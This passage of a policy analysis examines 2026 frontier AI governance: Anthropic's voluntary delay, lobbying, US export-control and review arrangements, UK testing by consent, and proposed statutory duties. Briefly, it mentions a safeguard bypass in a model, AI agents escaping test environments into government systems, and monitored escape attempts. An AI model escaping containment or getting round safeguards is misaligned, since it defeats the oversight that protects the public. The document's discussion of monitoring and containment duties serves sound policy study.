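The six-week delay gains only a few days, largely because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The delay also happens only once, while a waiting period applies to each new model. So the estimate does not show that a delay fails because only one company adopts it. The same narrow delay might not gain much time even if a law imposed it on every developer.

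The estimate also leaves out the main purpose of the delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal and its next model better aligned, the delay may reduce risk even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. But the company can't give everyone else more time on its own, since a rival at the same level can keep going.

Some critics consider even the waiting period far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver should stop instead.

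### What developers ask for and what they fund

Anthropic has asked for binding rules on all frontier developers, including itself. In September Amodei asked governments to make other frontier companies let independent evaluators work inside them, as Anthropic had already agreed to do. In November he proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and independent evaluators inside each company. It would also let the government block a dangerous model.

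The waiting period Amodei wants for everyone is at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted. The difference may reflect how much longer Anthropic would wait if its rivals had to as well, or only that asking for a law is easier than waiting. Hashim judged Anthropic's leaked draft bill weak, so it matters whether the company's lobbyists promote that draft or Amodei's stronger proposals in 2027.

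Anthropic's political actions broadly match the policies it asks for. It endorsed California's SB 53 before the governor signed it, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Critics reply that a large company may welcome rules that burden smaller rivals more than itself.

OpenAI's position has varied more. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". OpenAI also opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should handle frontier safety. But in September 2026 it asked for binding rules in Britain, less than three months before Reynolds rejected compulsory testing. A developer that asks for rules seems less likely to leave because of them, though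 this depends on which rules it meant.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has been a major donor to Leading the Future, a campaign group that raised $125 million in 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman gave his own money, so the donations are better evidence of his views than of OpenAI's policy. The group says it wants one national framework instead of differing state laws, which is compatible with asking for national rules, but anyone making that argument should be able to name a national bill they support.

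Meta set up its own campaign groups in 2025 and spent about $26 million on federal lobbying that year, compared with about $3 million each for OpenAI and Anthropic. These totals cover lobbying on many subjects and don't show which side a company took on an AI bill, so its comments on particular clauses are more useful evidence.

### Three explanations for the same behaviour

Some people think that competition without rules forces careful developers to retreat. Anthropic's February policy supports this view. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. All three have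 an interest in saying so. But the November delay shows that Anthropic had some freedom to slow down, at least for a few weeks.

Others think the companies chose to race and now use the lack of laws as an excuse. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited the February policy change. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, doubted that an earlier Anthropic proposal for a global slowdown was genuine.

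More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week, including safety researchers and people who want faster AI development. The signatures are good evidence of widespread distrust, but they aren't evidence of why Anthropic acts as it does. Amodei's own account is more useful for that. He writes that a company's good example has more influence if the company is in the lead, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic chose to try to lead, and its progress adds to the pressure on OpenAI and Google. The two explanations may both be partly right, because a company can enter a race freely and still find it hard to leave.

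Even Amodei, a leading advocate of competing on safety, doesn't think competition is enough without a law. He says only that care "sometimes" influences customers, calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and asks for legislation. There is some support for the more optimistic view that voluntary care attracts customers and needs no law. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one in 2023, and Anthropic's revenue overtook OpenAI's in early 2026. But publishing a framework takes little effort, and many customers may have chosen Anthropic's models because they are good at programming.

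### Evidence that would separate them

The explanations lead to different predictions, which outsiders could check if developers disclosed more.

| Evidence | Competition forces retreats | Companies choose to race | Care attracts customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing time | Falls when a rival is close and recovers when the lead grows | Stays short even with a comfortable lead | Stays long even when a rival is close |
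| Response to a bill that binds all close rivals | Support, even for costly clauses | Support for rules in general, but opposition to costly clauses | Little objection to duties the company already meets |
| Business after a costly delay | Customers leave for faster rivals | No clear prediction | Customers stay or buy more |

Researchers can collect some of this evidence from Anthropic's delay by recording whether pretraining starts in January, whether OpenAI and Google change their schedules, and whether business customers switch providers. One delay will provide only limited evidence, because customers also respond to price and quality, and the effects on sales may not appear until the model's release months later.

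Internal records would be more direct evidence. A legislature could ask each developer for the documents its leaders used when they set release dates and decided how long to test. It should ask about periods when the developer was well ahead as well as periods when a rival was close, because a developer that cut its testing even with a clear lead can't easily blame competition.

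## Judging arrangements that stand in for a law

In June 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw its best models for almost three weeks, although the United States had no federal law on frontier AI. A government without an AI statute can still put a lot of pressure on developers.

The federal government can use older laws written for other purposes, as the Commerce Department did when it applied export controls to Anthropic. It can also use its power as a customer. According to R Street's *The Fable Fiasco*, President Trump ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had never before given an American company.

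Milder methods include public promises and testing agreements. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. Developers may agree to these milder methods partly because they fear the harsher ones, so they may not be able to refuse safely even when an arrangement is called voluntary.

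### A test with six questions

De Mooy (2026) asked in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* how officials choose which new models to review, how long a review can last, who gets early access, how a developer can challenge a decision and what the public will learn. The test below draws on those questions and adds some that matter to a developer planning several years ahead.

1. Which developers does the arrangement cover? A developer should be able to find out before it trains a model, and the same rules should apply to its closest rivals.
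2. What has the government published? If outsiders can't read the rules, they can't check that officials treat developers alike.
3. Can a developer refuse? The best evidence is what happened to one that did.
4. What does a breach cost?
5. Can a developer appeal to someone other than the officials who made the decision?
6. Would the arrangement survive a change of government?

A developer that can't safely refuse an arrangement and can't appeal it bears the burdens of a law without the protections. But an arrangement that any developer can refuse without penalty restrains only those that would have been careful anyway. The United States produced an example of each in 2026.

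### The June order and the Fable 5 shutdown

President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might therefore go unreviewed if it was poor at hacking.

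The review of up to 30 days comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", as Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out, though news reports often describe it as coming before public release. The order doesn't define those partners or limit how long everyone else must wait. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, so no outsider can catch mistakes.

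The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign users of Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5, and gave it 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Cooperating with government reviewers did not protect Anthropic. The American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its launch, according to the think tank CEPA.

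Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets out both sides' accounts of the dispute over Fable 5. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said a trusted company had found a way around the model's safeguards, that this could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Outsiders can't tell who was right, because the government published neither its order nor a standard for how dangerous a model must be before officials stop it.

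The department lifted the controls on 30 June. The broadcaster DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. The department could restore the controls if Anthropic failed to do so. These are sensible duties for a frontier law, but here they applied to Anthropic and not to its rivals.

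### Who decided on access to new models

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It said the government had requested this and that it had told the government who the partners were. According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a memo to staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

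Later that month CNBC reported that a new programme, Gold Eagle, would require government approval for the lists of partners that get early access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Quartz (2026) quotes a White House official who denied this, saying that the administration does not approve private companies' releases, that working with it is voluntary, and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

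The denial is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo. Altman knew how the GPT-5.6 launch had worked and had little reason to exaggerate the government's role to his own staff, though the memo reached the public through a leak. The evidence for Gold Eagle is weaker because it comes from unnamed sources. Officials fairly clearly influenced who could use GPT-5.6, but it is less clear whether they set up a permanent system for later models.

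### The unpublished framework of August

Officials discussed the finished framework with AI companies on 4 August. According to Ramkumar's Wall Street Journal story *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026), the framework applied to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability and exempted American open-weight models. Ramkumar's sources expected it to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta or SpaceX. They also warned that companies and the White House might disagree about what counts as state-of-the-art.

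The framework does not cover Chinese developers either. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said it "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3. Quartz reports that Kimi K3 came close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in tests and beat both on at least one benchmark. An American developer could therefore spend a month in review while customers download a comparable model that no American official has examined.

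CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had not published the framework by 10 September, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that it was still secret in mid-October. There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests themselves secret, since a published hacking test could show attackers what officials worry about. But De Mooy points out that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the methods of assessment stayed classified. The White House could publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, the time limits for the review and the ways to challenge a decision.

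### The September accord and the December deadlines

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

- controls on each model's abilities and behaviour, during training and after release
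- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The accord is broader than the June review because it covers biological and chemical risks and models that break into systems unintentionally. It also goes further than the state laws because it calls for an outside auditor. But it creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The text says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

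In October the president's new AI task force warned companies that late reports of incidents "will not be tolerated". Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, cites a Bloomberg report that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting. The warning would be stronger if the task force had named a penalty.

The accord had no dates until 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what the companies then agreed to do:

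| Deadline | Promise |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to check that models are safe |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check compliance |

Dates make it easier to notice a broken promise, but most of these promises are easy to keep. A company can hire an auditor on 31 December and give it very little to do, because the audit has no deadline. The company also chooses the auditor, so a January announcement will not by itself amount to independent verification. Readers would learn more from knowing which models the auditor could examine, whether it could publish its findings, and whether the company ever delayed a release because of them.

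### Who directs the government's testers

The Commerce Department's testing centre, formerly called CAISI, might have provided a more independent check. But PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, reports that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. De Mooy adds that the administration reportedly told the centre in June to stop publishing its model assessments.

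Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and a White House may have good reasons to want test results quickly. But staff may soften a finding about a favoured company, or look harder for faults in a disfavoured one. If the centre published its results, outside experts could at least look for signs of bias.

### Is this licensing?

Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission before it releases a model, officials can refuse, and releasing without permission is penalised. The June order requires no permission, but critics argue that later events created something similar to licensing. The left-leaning Center for American Progress thinks the steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did. R Street, a free-market think tank, calls the Fable 5 directive the compulsory approval system that the order had disclaimed. Supporters of licensing also disliked the directive. Transformer's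 *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it "the worst version" of a licence, because the decision was arbitrary and came after customers had started using the model.

Lawyers who advise companies reach a similar conclusion by looking at the risk to their clients. The law firm HSF Kramer puts the word "voluntary" in quotation marks and warns that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky not to take part. Spencer Fane, another law firm, considers the framework coercive in practice because breaking an export order can bring criminal penalties.

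However, the government's power to do this is legally uncertain. Rozenshtein, a law professor, finds it plausible that export law covers a model's weights, but far from clear that letting a foreigner use a model over the internet counts as an export. A Harvard Law Review essay compares model access with ordinary software, where export rules on sharing technology with foreigners exclude the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert might reconstruct the secret source code from it. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, so its dispute didn't bring the question before a court. Legion, a legal technology company with Canadian staff, did sue over its loss of access.

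The White House's denial is accurate about the text of the order, but a developer with a leading closed model would be unwise to rely on that denial. "Licensing in practice" fairly describes the summer of 2026 for OpenAI and Anthropic, though it fits Meta and the developers of open models much less well. The MONITOR Act, a Senate proposal, would make approval before release a legal requirement.

### Britain's tests by consent

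Britain's AI Security Institute can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. In September, two months after Narayan defended this voluntary approach to MPs, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this had never happened before with an Anthropic model. The company faced no penalty because it had broken no rule.

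*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) presents this as Anthropic's choice. But on 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get new models from either company. The two rivals probably didn't lose interest in British testing independently in the same month.

The US government is the more likely cause of the wider interruption. Narayan said on 12 October that the institute would keep its early access. The statement followed what Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, calls a White House hold. This and the Cabinet Office's acknowledgement of US involvement are good evidence that American officials limited sharing with Britain for a time, though the hold may not explain the earlier decision on Mythos 5.1.

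It is less clear whether a written American rule requires such limits. The June order doesn't mention foreign governments. If a foreign testing body counts as a "trusted partner", the order would let American officials see a model up to 30 days before the British do and help decide whether the British see it at all. Conner listed sharing with foreign governments among the questions the secret framework left open.

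A British testing law would have helped if Anthropic had preferred not to take part. It would have helped less against an American hold, because Anthropic could not have obeyed both governments. Britain could have refused to let the company sell the model until the institute had tested it, but British customers would have had to wait. Britain needs an agreement with Washington to protect its early access, whether or not it passes a law.

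### Comparing the arrangements

The six questions give different answers for the three arrangements:

| Question | American review | White House accord | British testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers does it cover? | Makers of closed American models with top hacking ability | The six that signed | Those that agree to each test |
| What has the government published? | The June order, but not the framework | The accord and its deadlines | Some general information, but no running list of models received |
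| Can a developer refuse? | On paper, but at some risk | Yes | Yes |
| What does a breach cost? | Nothing under the order, but officials may use export controls | Bad publicity | Bad publicity |
| Can a developer appeal? | The order gives no such right; a court could hear a challenge to export controls | No penalty to appeal against | No penalty to appeal against |
| Would it survive a change of government? | A president can revoke the order, but export powers would remain | Only if the companies and the next president want it to | Only if ministers and developers want it to |

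### What this means for a safety-focused developer

These arrangements can be made quickly. The White House finished its framework about two months after the order, far less time than the EU needed for its AI Act. Officials can also correct a mistake quickly. Anthropic got its models back 18 days after the export order. HSF Kramer suggests that negotiating may bring faster and better results than going to court, but if developers always negotiate, the limits of the government's power remain unclear.

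A careful developer can plan for a 30-day review, especially if it would have spent those weeks testing anyway, but not for an order that arrives after launch and takes effect within 90 minutes. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), drawing on a Politico story, reports that industry representatives were afraid to press the White House for answers in case it responded with export controls. One adviser said that companies were "walking on eggshells". A developer in that position can't easily find out whether a new safeguard would satisfy officials, so it has less reason to pay for one.

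Secret standards may also discourage outside testing. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers, reportedly found the weakness in Fable 5. If a partner's report can take a model off the market, other developers may let fewer partners look for faults. A published standard would reduce this problem, because developers would know which faults are serious enough to stop a release and which they can fix while customers keep using the model.

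A company that criticises the government has particular reason to worry about unequal treatment. Anthropic was already in court with the administration when the export order arrived, and Rozenshtein notes that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Officials may have issued the order because they believed Fable 5's safeguards were unusually weak, not to punish Anthropic. But without published criteria, even a justified decision can look like revenge, and rivals may learn to avoid political quarrels instead of improving their safeguards.

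The accord treats its signatories more equally but gives a careful company little protection. If one company hires a strict auditor and delays a model for six weeks on the auditor's advice, while a rival hires a lenient auditor and releases on time, both have kept their promises. The accord has no penalties, unlike the enforceable pledges in Han and colleagues' race model, and each company writes its own "minimum internal standards". So it doesn't give Anthropic or OpenAI the assurance about rivals that their own safety policies call for.

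A government could fix several of these faults without a statute. De Mooy recommends a maximum review period after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a named legal power and explain why. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, assess the models before the NSA decides. The accord's signatories could publish their auditors' names, terms of work and main findings.

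An executive order can't create new penalties or a compulsory licence unless an existing law allows it, as De Mooy points out. It also can't bind the next president. Some spending on safety pays off only if a developer's rivals do the same. A developer deciding whether to spend that money needs a statute to give it some assurance that the rules can be enforced and will outlast the current president.

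## Choosing the duties the law should contain

A statute can outlast a president and bind every frontier developer, but whether it helps a careful one depends on what it requires. Suppose a careful developer spends eight weeks testing a new model and its closest rival spends two. If the law only makes both companies publish a description of their tests, the careful one is still six weeks behind. If the law requires at least six weeks of testing, the rival has to do most of the same work, and the gap shrinks to two weeks.

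A duty therefore protects careful developers if a careless one would have to spend significant time or money to comply, and if an outsider could find out that it hadn't complied. Some popular duties fail one of these conditions but may still be worth having for other reasons.

### The ten gaps as a checklist

In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's framework. They make a good checklist for any country:

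1. Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. The government has no legal right of access to models.
3. Nobody independent has to verify developers' safety claims.
4. Controls are too weak on training, on containment and on a developer's own use of a model before release.
5. Developers don't have to produce evidence of safety before release.
6. Developers don't have to report incidents.
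7. The government can't restrict or halt a model.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse.
9. The rules on liability and redress are inadequate.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The list has no separate entry for limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, which one of the bills in Congress includes.

The committee also named five approaches that may have to work together: specific rules for known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for people who misuse models, and international agreement. A general duty to prevent harm is the main alternative to a list of specific duties. Britain has regulated workplaces this way since 1974. Employers must protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", and inspectors and courts work out what that means in each industry. Such a duty can cover new technology without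 a new law. But frontier AI has no settled practice to judge a company against, so until a court ruled, a developer could claim that two weeks of testing was all anyone could reasonably expect. A general duty would work better as a backup to a few specific duties than as a replacement for them.

### Defining acceptable risk

The first gap affects all the others, because an official can't judge a test result without knowing how much danger is too much. Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer has done enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

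This rule would let a developer justify large risks by forecasting large benefits. A 1% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $10 billion. A company that forecasts $50 billion in benefits would pass easily, and officials would struggle to disprove the forecast. The people harmed by the disaster may also not be the ones who get the benefits. The rule would also treat rivals unequally, since a company with more optimistic forecasts could take larger risks.

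A fixed limit on risk would treat all developers alike. Britain's Health and Safety Executive generally considers a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 intolerable for members of the public, but nobody can estimate the risk from a frontier model that precisely. A more practical rule would list dangerous abilities, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, and, for each, the safeguards a developer must have in place before releasing a model that has it. Regulators would have to update the list, but two developers with equally dangerous models would face the same conditions.

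### What is already law and what Congress is considering

Three federal bills would go further than the state laws. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published its draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

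The table's entries for FRONTIER follow the July version unless marked otherwise. A bill missing from a row may still touch on the subject.

| Duty | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act as amended) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) | Bills in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow, from January 2027 | Code: write one, follow it and give it to the Commission | FRONTIER, SAFE AI |
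| Testing before release | Publish summaries; no minimum amount | Publish summaries; no minimum amount | Evaluate models with systemic risk | SAFE AI: tests by government; MONITOR: approval before release |
| Checks before internal use | Report risk assessments to the state | Cover the risk in the framework | Code: lighter checks during development | SAFE AI: tests by government; FRONTIER: explain in the framework |
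| Independent verification | Disclose the role of outside assessors | Disclose the role of outside assessors | Code: outside evaluators, with exceptions | FRONTIER and MONITOR: independent organisations; SAFE AI: government evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Code: first report within 2 to 15 days | FRONTIER, SAFE AI |
| Power to stop a model | None | None | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | All three |
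| Release of weights | No special rule | No special rule | Open models with systemic risk get no exemption | FRONTIER: new risk assessment |
| Liability to third parties | General law | General law | Product liability rules that cover software, due from 9 December 2026 | SAFE AI |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who handle the most serious risks | General employment law | EU whistleblower law | An earlier draft of FRONTIER |
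| Limits on pace | None | None | None | SAFE AI |

The EU column makes the duties look stronger than they are, because the details in the code don't bind every developer. A developer can refuse to sign the code and try to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

### A safety framework the developer must follow

The California and New York laws make the promises in a company's published framework legally binding. The July FRONTIER bill is similar, but a federal official would set minimum requirements. A developer that made an important change to its framework would have to publish its reasons within 30 days.

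A duty to write and follow a safety framework adds little work for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which already have frameworks. It also requires little of a careless rival, which can write an undemanding one. The duty can even discourage ambitious promises. If one company promises to halt training when its security falls short and another promises to "consider appropriate measures", only the promise to halt is clear enough to enforce. A sensible lawyer would advise the first company to adopt the second's vaguer wording. This may be why Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their legal frameworks separate from their broader safety policies.

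A regulator would reduce the problem by setting minimum contents for developers' plans. The law could also let developers label anything above the minimum as a goal. If a developer missed a goal, the regulator could demand an explanation but not impose a fine. The careful company could then keep its ambitious plans public without extra legal risk.

### What California's transparency duties can verify

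In a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ziosi and twelve co-authors studied how to put SB 53 into practice. They value the law mainly as a way to gather evidence for later rules.

The Carnegie study identifies early choices that will shape the results for years, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports. It also concludes that California still has to strengthen the supply of capable evaluators, get the government enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility of AI that fully automates AI research. The need for better evaluators and fuller incident reports suggests that it is easier for the state to trust what companies tell it than to verify it.

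Some of the authors have ties to the organisations involved. One has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic. They know the subject well but may not be impartial about the law.

The limits of transparency follow fairly directly from what the law makes public:

| Outsiders can check | Outsiders can't check |
|---|---|
| Whether a developer has a framework and when it changed | Whether its danger thresholds are sensible |
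| Whether it reported the tests it had promised | Whether it ran them thoroughly and reported every bad result |
| Whether it says that outside assessors took part | What the assessors saw, and whether the company took their advice |
| Whether its reports are shorter than a rival's | Whether it also tested less |

Publication is most useful for catching contradictions. A journalist can notice if a framework promises a test that the model's report omits. California also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that invents a result takes a legal risk. But a company can test briefly, report the test accurately, and still save the time that a careful rival spends on testing.

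### Testing before release

A duty to test closes the gap in testing time only if it sets a minimum. Legislators could require a minimum number of days, but a developer could leave the model idle for most of them, and a company that hired more testers to finish early would gain nothing. Legislators could instead list the required tests, but the list would soon be out of date.

A better measure might be how long outside testers have with the model. For example, the law could require developers to give a government institute or licensed evaluator full access for at least 30 days before release. The date access began and the release date are both easy to check. The developer can run its own tests during the same period, so the rule would barely delay a company that would have spent those weeks testing anyway. A minor update could qualify for a shorter period.

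Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) proposes mandatory government testing before release for models at the "true frontier", with less outside scrutiny for less risky models. TechTarget's *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it* (2026) reports that OpenAI had called for mandatory national legislation in September, though general support for a law is weak evidence that a company would accept a particular testing period.

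The hardest objection to answer is that the tests aren't good enough. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that a proposed federal framework's severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits depended on methods that do not yet exist. Anthropic's inconclusive biology studies also support this objection. If officials must certify that a model is safe, poor tests could lead them to block harmless models or approve dangerous ones.

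The objection is much weaker against a duty to give testers access, because testers can find serious faults without being able to prove that none remain. Regulators would do better to start by requiring access and publishing a list of findings that would justify delay, then add pass marks for individual tests once researchers trust them.

### Testing before internal use

Developers use their best models internally before anyone else can, and some dangers begin during that internal use. The committee's report mentions AI agents that broke out of test environments and accessed government systems. A developer can also use an unreleased model to speed up research on the next one, so a company that delays internal use for testing may fall further behind its rivals than if it delayed a product launch. Anthropic's 14-day wait before such research is voluntary, and its rivals have no legal duty to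 wait.

The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before both internal and external deployment. A duty like this would place on careless companies a burden that Anthropic currently bears alone, during some of the most valuable weeks in the competition.

However, internal use has no clear starting date. A model changes every day while it trains, and engineers have to use it to test it, so the law can't forbid all use before testing. A workable trigger could be the first time the model is given to staff outside the testing team, gets passwords to real systems, or starts doing research for its successor. California's law has a similar provision, under which companies must explain how they decide to use a model "extensively" internally.

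Containment needs its own rule, because a test can be dangerous if an agent escapes from it. It could require developers to isolate tests of hacking ability from the internet, keep logs that the model can't alter, and show evaluators that the isolation works. These measures are tedious and customers don't see them, so a company under pressure would be tempted to skimp on them. Outsiders couldn't tell from a published report whether it had, so this duty depends heavily on inspection.

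### Independent verification

An auditor can check whether a company follows its own framework, or whether the framework is good enough. A company with a weak framework could pass the first check every year.

The July FRONTIER bill includes both. Large developers would need an annual compliance audit, and the auditor and the company could not have a financial interest in each other. The very largest would also need a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, this organisation would have access to unredacted records at any time and would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

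The bill also gives the verifier a reason to be strict. The verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had found the fault and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make.

Independent verification may help a careful developer more than any other duty. Anthropic has already agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, so a law requiring this would add little to its costs. The law would also provide evidence about rivals that Anthropic often lacks, and Anthropic's policy no longer promises a delay without that evidence. Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that legislation must require independent monitors at all companies.

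But if developers choose and pay their verifiers, the verifiers depend on the companies they check. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could take their business to the agency that offered the best rating. A careful developer that hired a strict verifier would get a long list of corrections, while a rival with a lenient one launched on time. The July bill would have Congress's audit office report every year on how independent the verifiers are, which might reveal the problem but wouldn't stop it. The regulator could instead assign verifiers to developers at random and collect the fees itself.

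The SAFE AI Act avoids this market by placing government evaluators inside companies. The main worry is then political pressure, especially after the reports about White House involvement with the Commerce Department's testers. Governments also struggle to match AI companies' salaries. Licensed private evaluators could do most of the testing, with a smaller government team repeating some of their tests without warning.

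### Incident reports

The main choice is whether developers must report only actual harm or also near misses. California's law, as passed in 2025, counts the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A developer would therefore not have to report a stolen frontier model under this duty until someone had been hurt. The July FRONTIER bill drops the condition in both cases.

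The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* finds a related flaw in the EU AI Act. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm an AI system leads to, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Legislators wrote that definition for AI systems and didn't adapt it when they added the rules on models. The code of practice partly fills the gap by asking signatories to report serious security breaches, including stolen weights, within five days.

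Reporting near misses takes little effort, but it can make a careful company look bad. Suppose one developer monitors all its internal agents and finds twelve attempts to escape, while another monitors a tenth of its own and finds one. If newspapers print the totals, the careful developer will appear twelve times as dangerous, and its managers may doubt that the monitoring was worth paying for.

Keeping reports confidential reduces this problem. California exempts incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use and whistleblowers' reports from its public records law, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. The state can share them with the legislature, the governor and federal agencies after considering trade secrets and security. But confidentiality prevents the public from seeing whether officials ignored a warning. California addresses this with a yearly report of anonymised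 totals, starting in 2027. A law could also penalise only companies that conceal incidents or fail to look for them, and promise not to punish prompt reports.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees often know that a company has skipped a test long before an auditor does. California protects staff whose work involves the most serious risks when they report a substantial danger or a breach of the law. It also requires large developers to give these staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

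Whistleblower protection puts almost no burden on a company with nothing to hide, and it makes the other duties harder to evade. For example, a manager who wants to backdate a test runs the risk that anyone who knows the real date will report it.

California's definition is narrow, however. A product engineer may see that colleagues have switched off a safeguard, even if safety isn't part of that engineer's job. Outside testers also see a lot and can lose contracts if they complain. The EU's whistleblower law covers contractors as well as employees. In Congress, the Great American AI Act borrowed whistleblower protections from an earlier bill, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The official summary of its successor, the July FRONTIER bill, has no section on such protections.

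Developers can fairly object that a disgruntled employee might reveal trade secrets or a method of attack. Protecting reports to a named government office, but not to the press, addresses most of this concern. The office would need staff who can understand a technical complaint. If it ignored a serious one, protecting disclosures to the press might still be justified.

### A power to delay or stop a model

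A careful developer can hold back a model after finding a dangerous ability in it, but this makes people little safer if a rival releases an equally dangerous model the next week. Giving the government power to block both releases solves this problem directly. That power also makes the clauses about rivals in companies' own policies less important, because a close rival without adequate safeguards would no longer be free to release its model.

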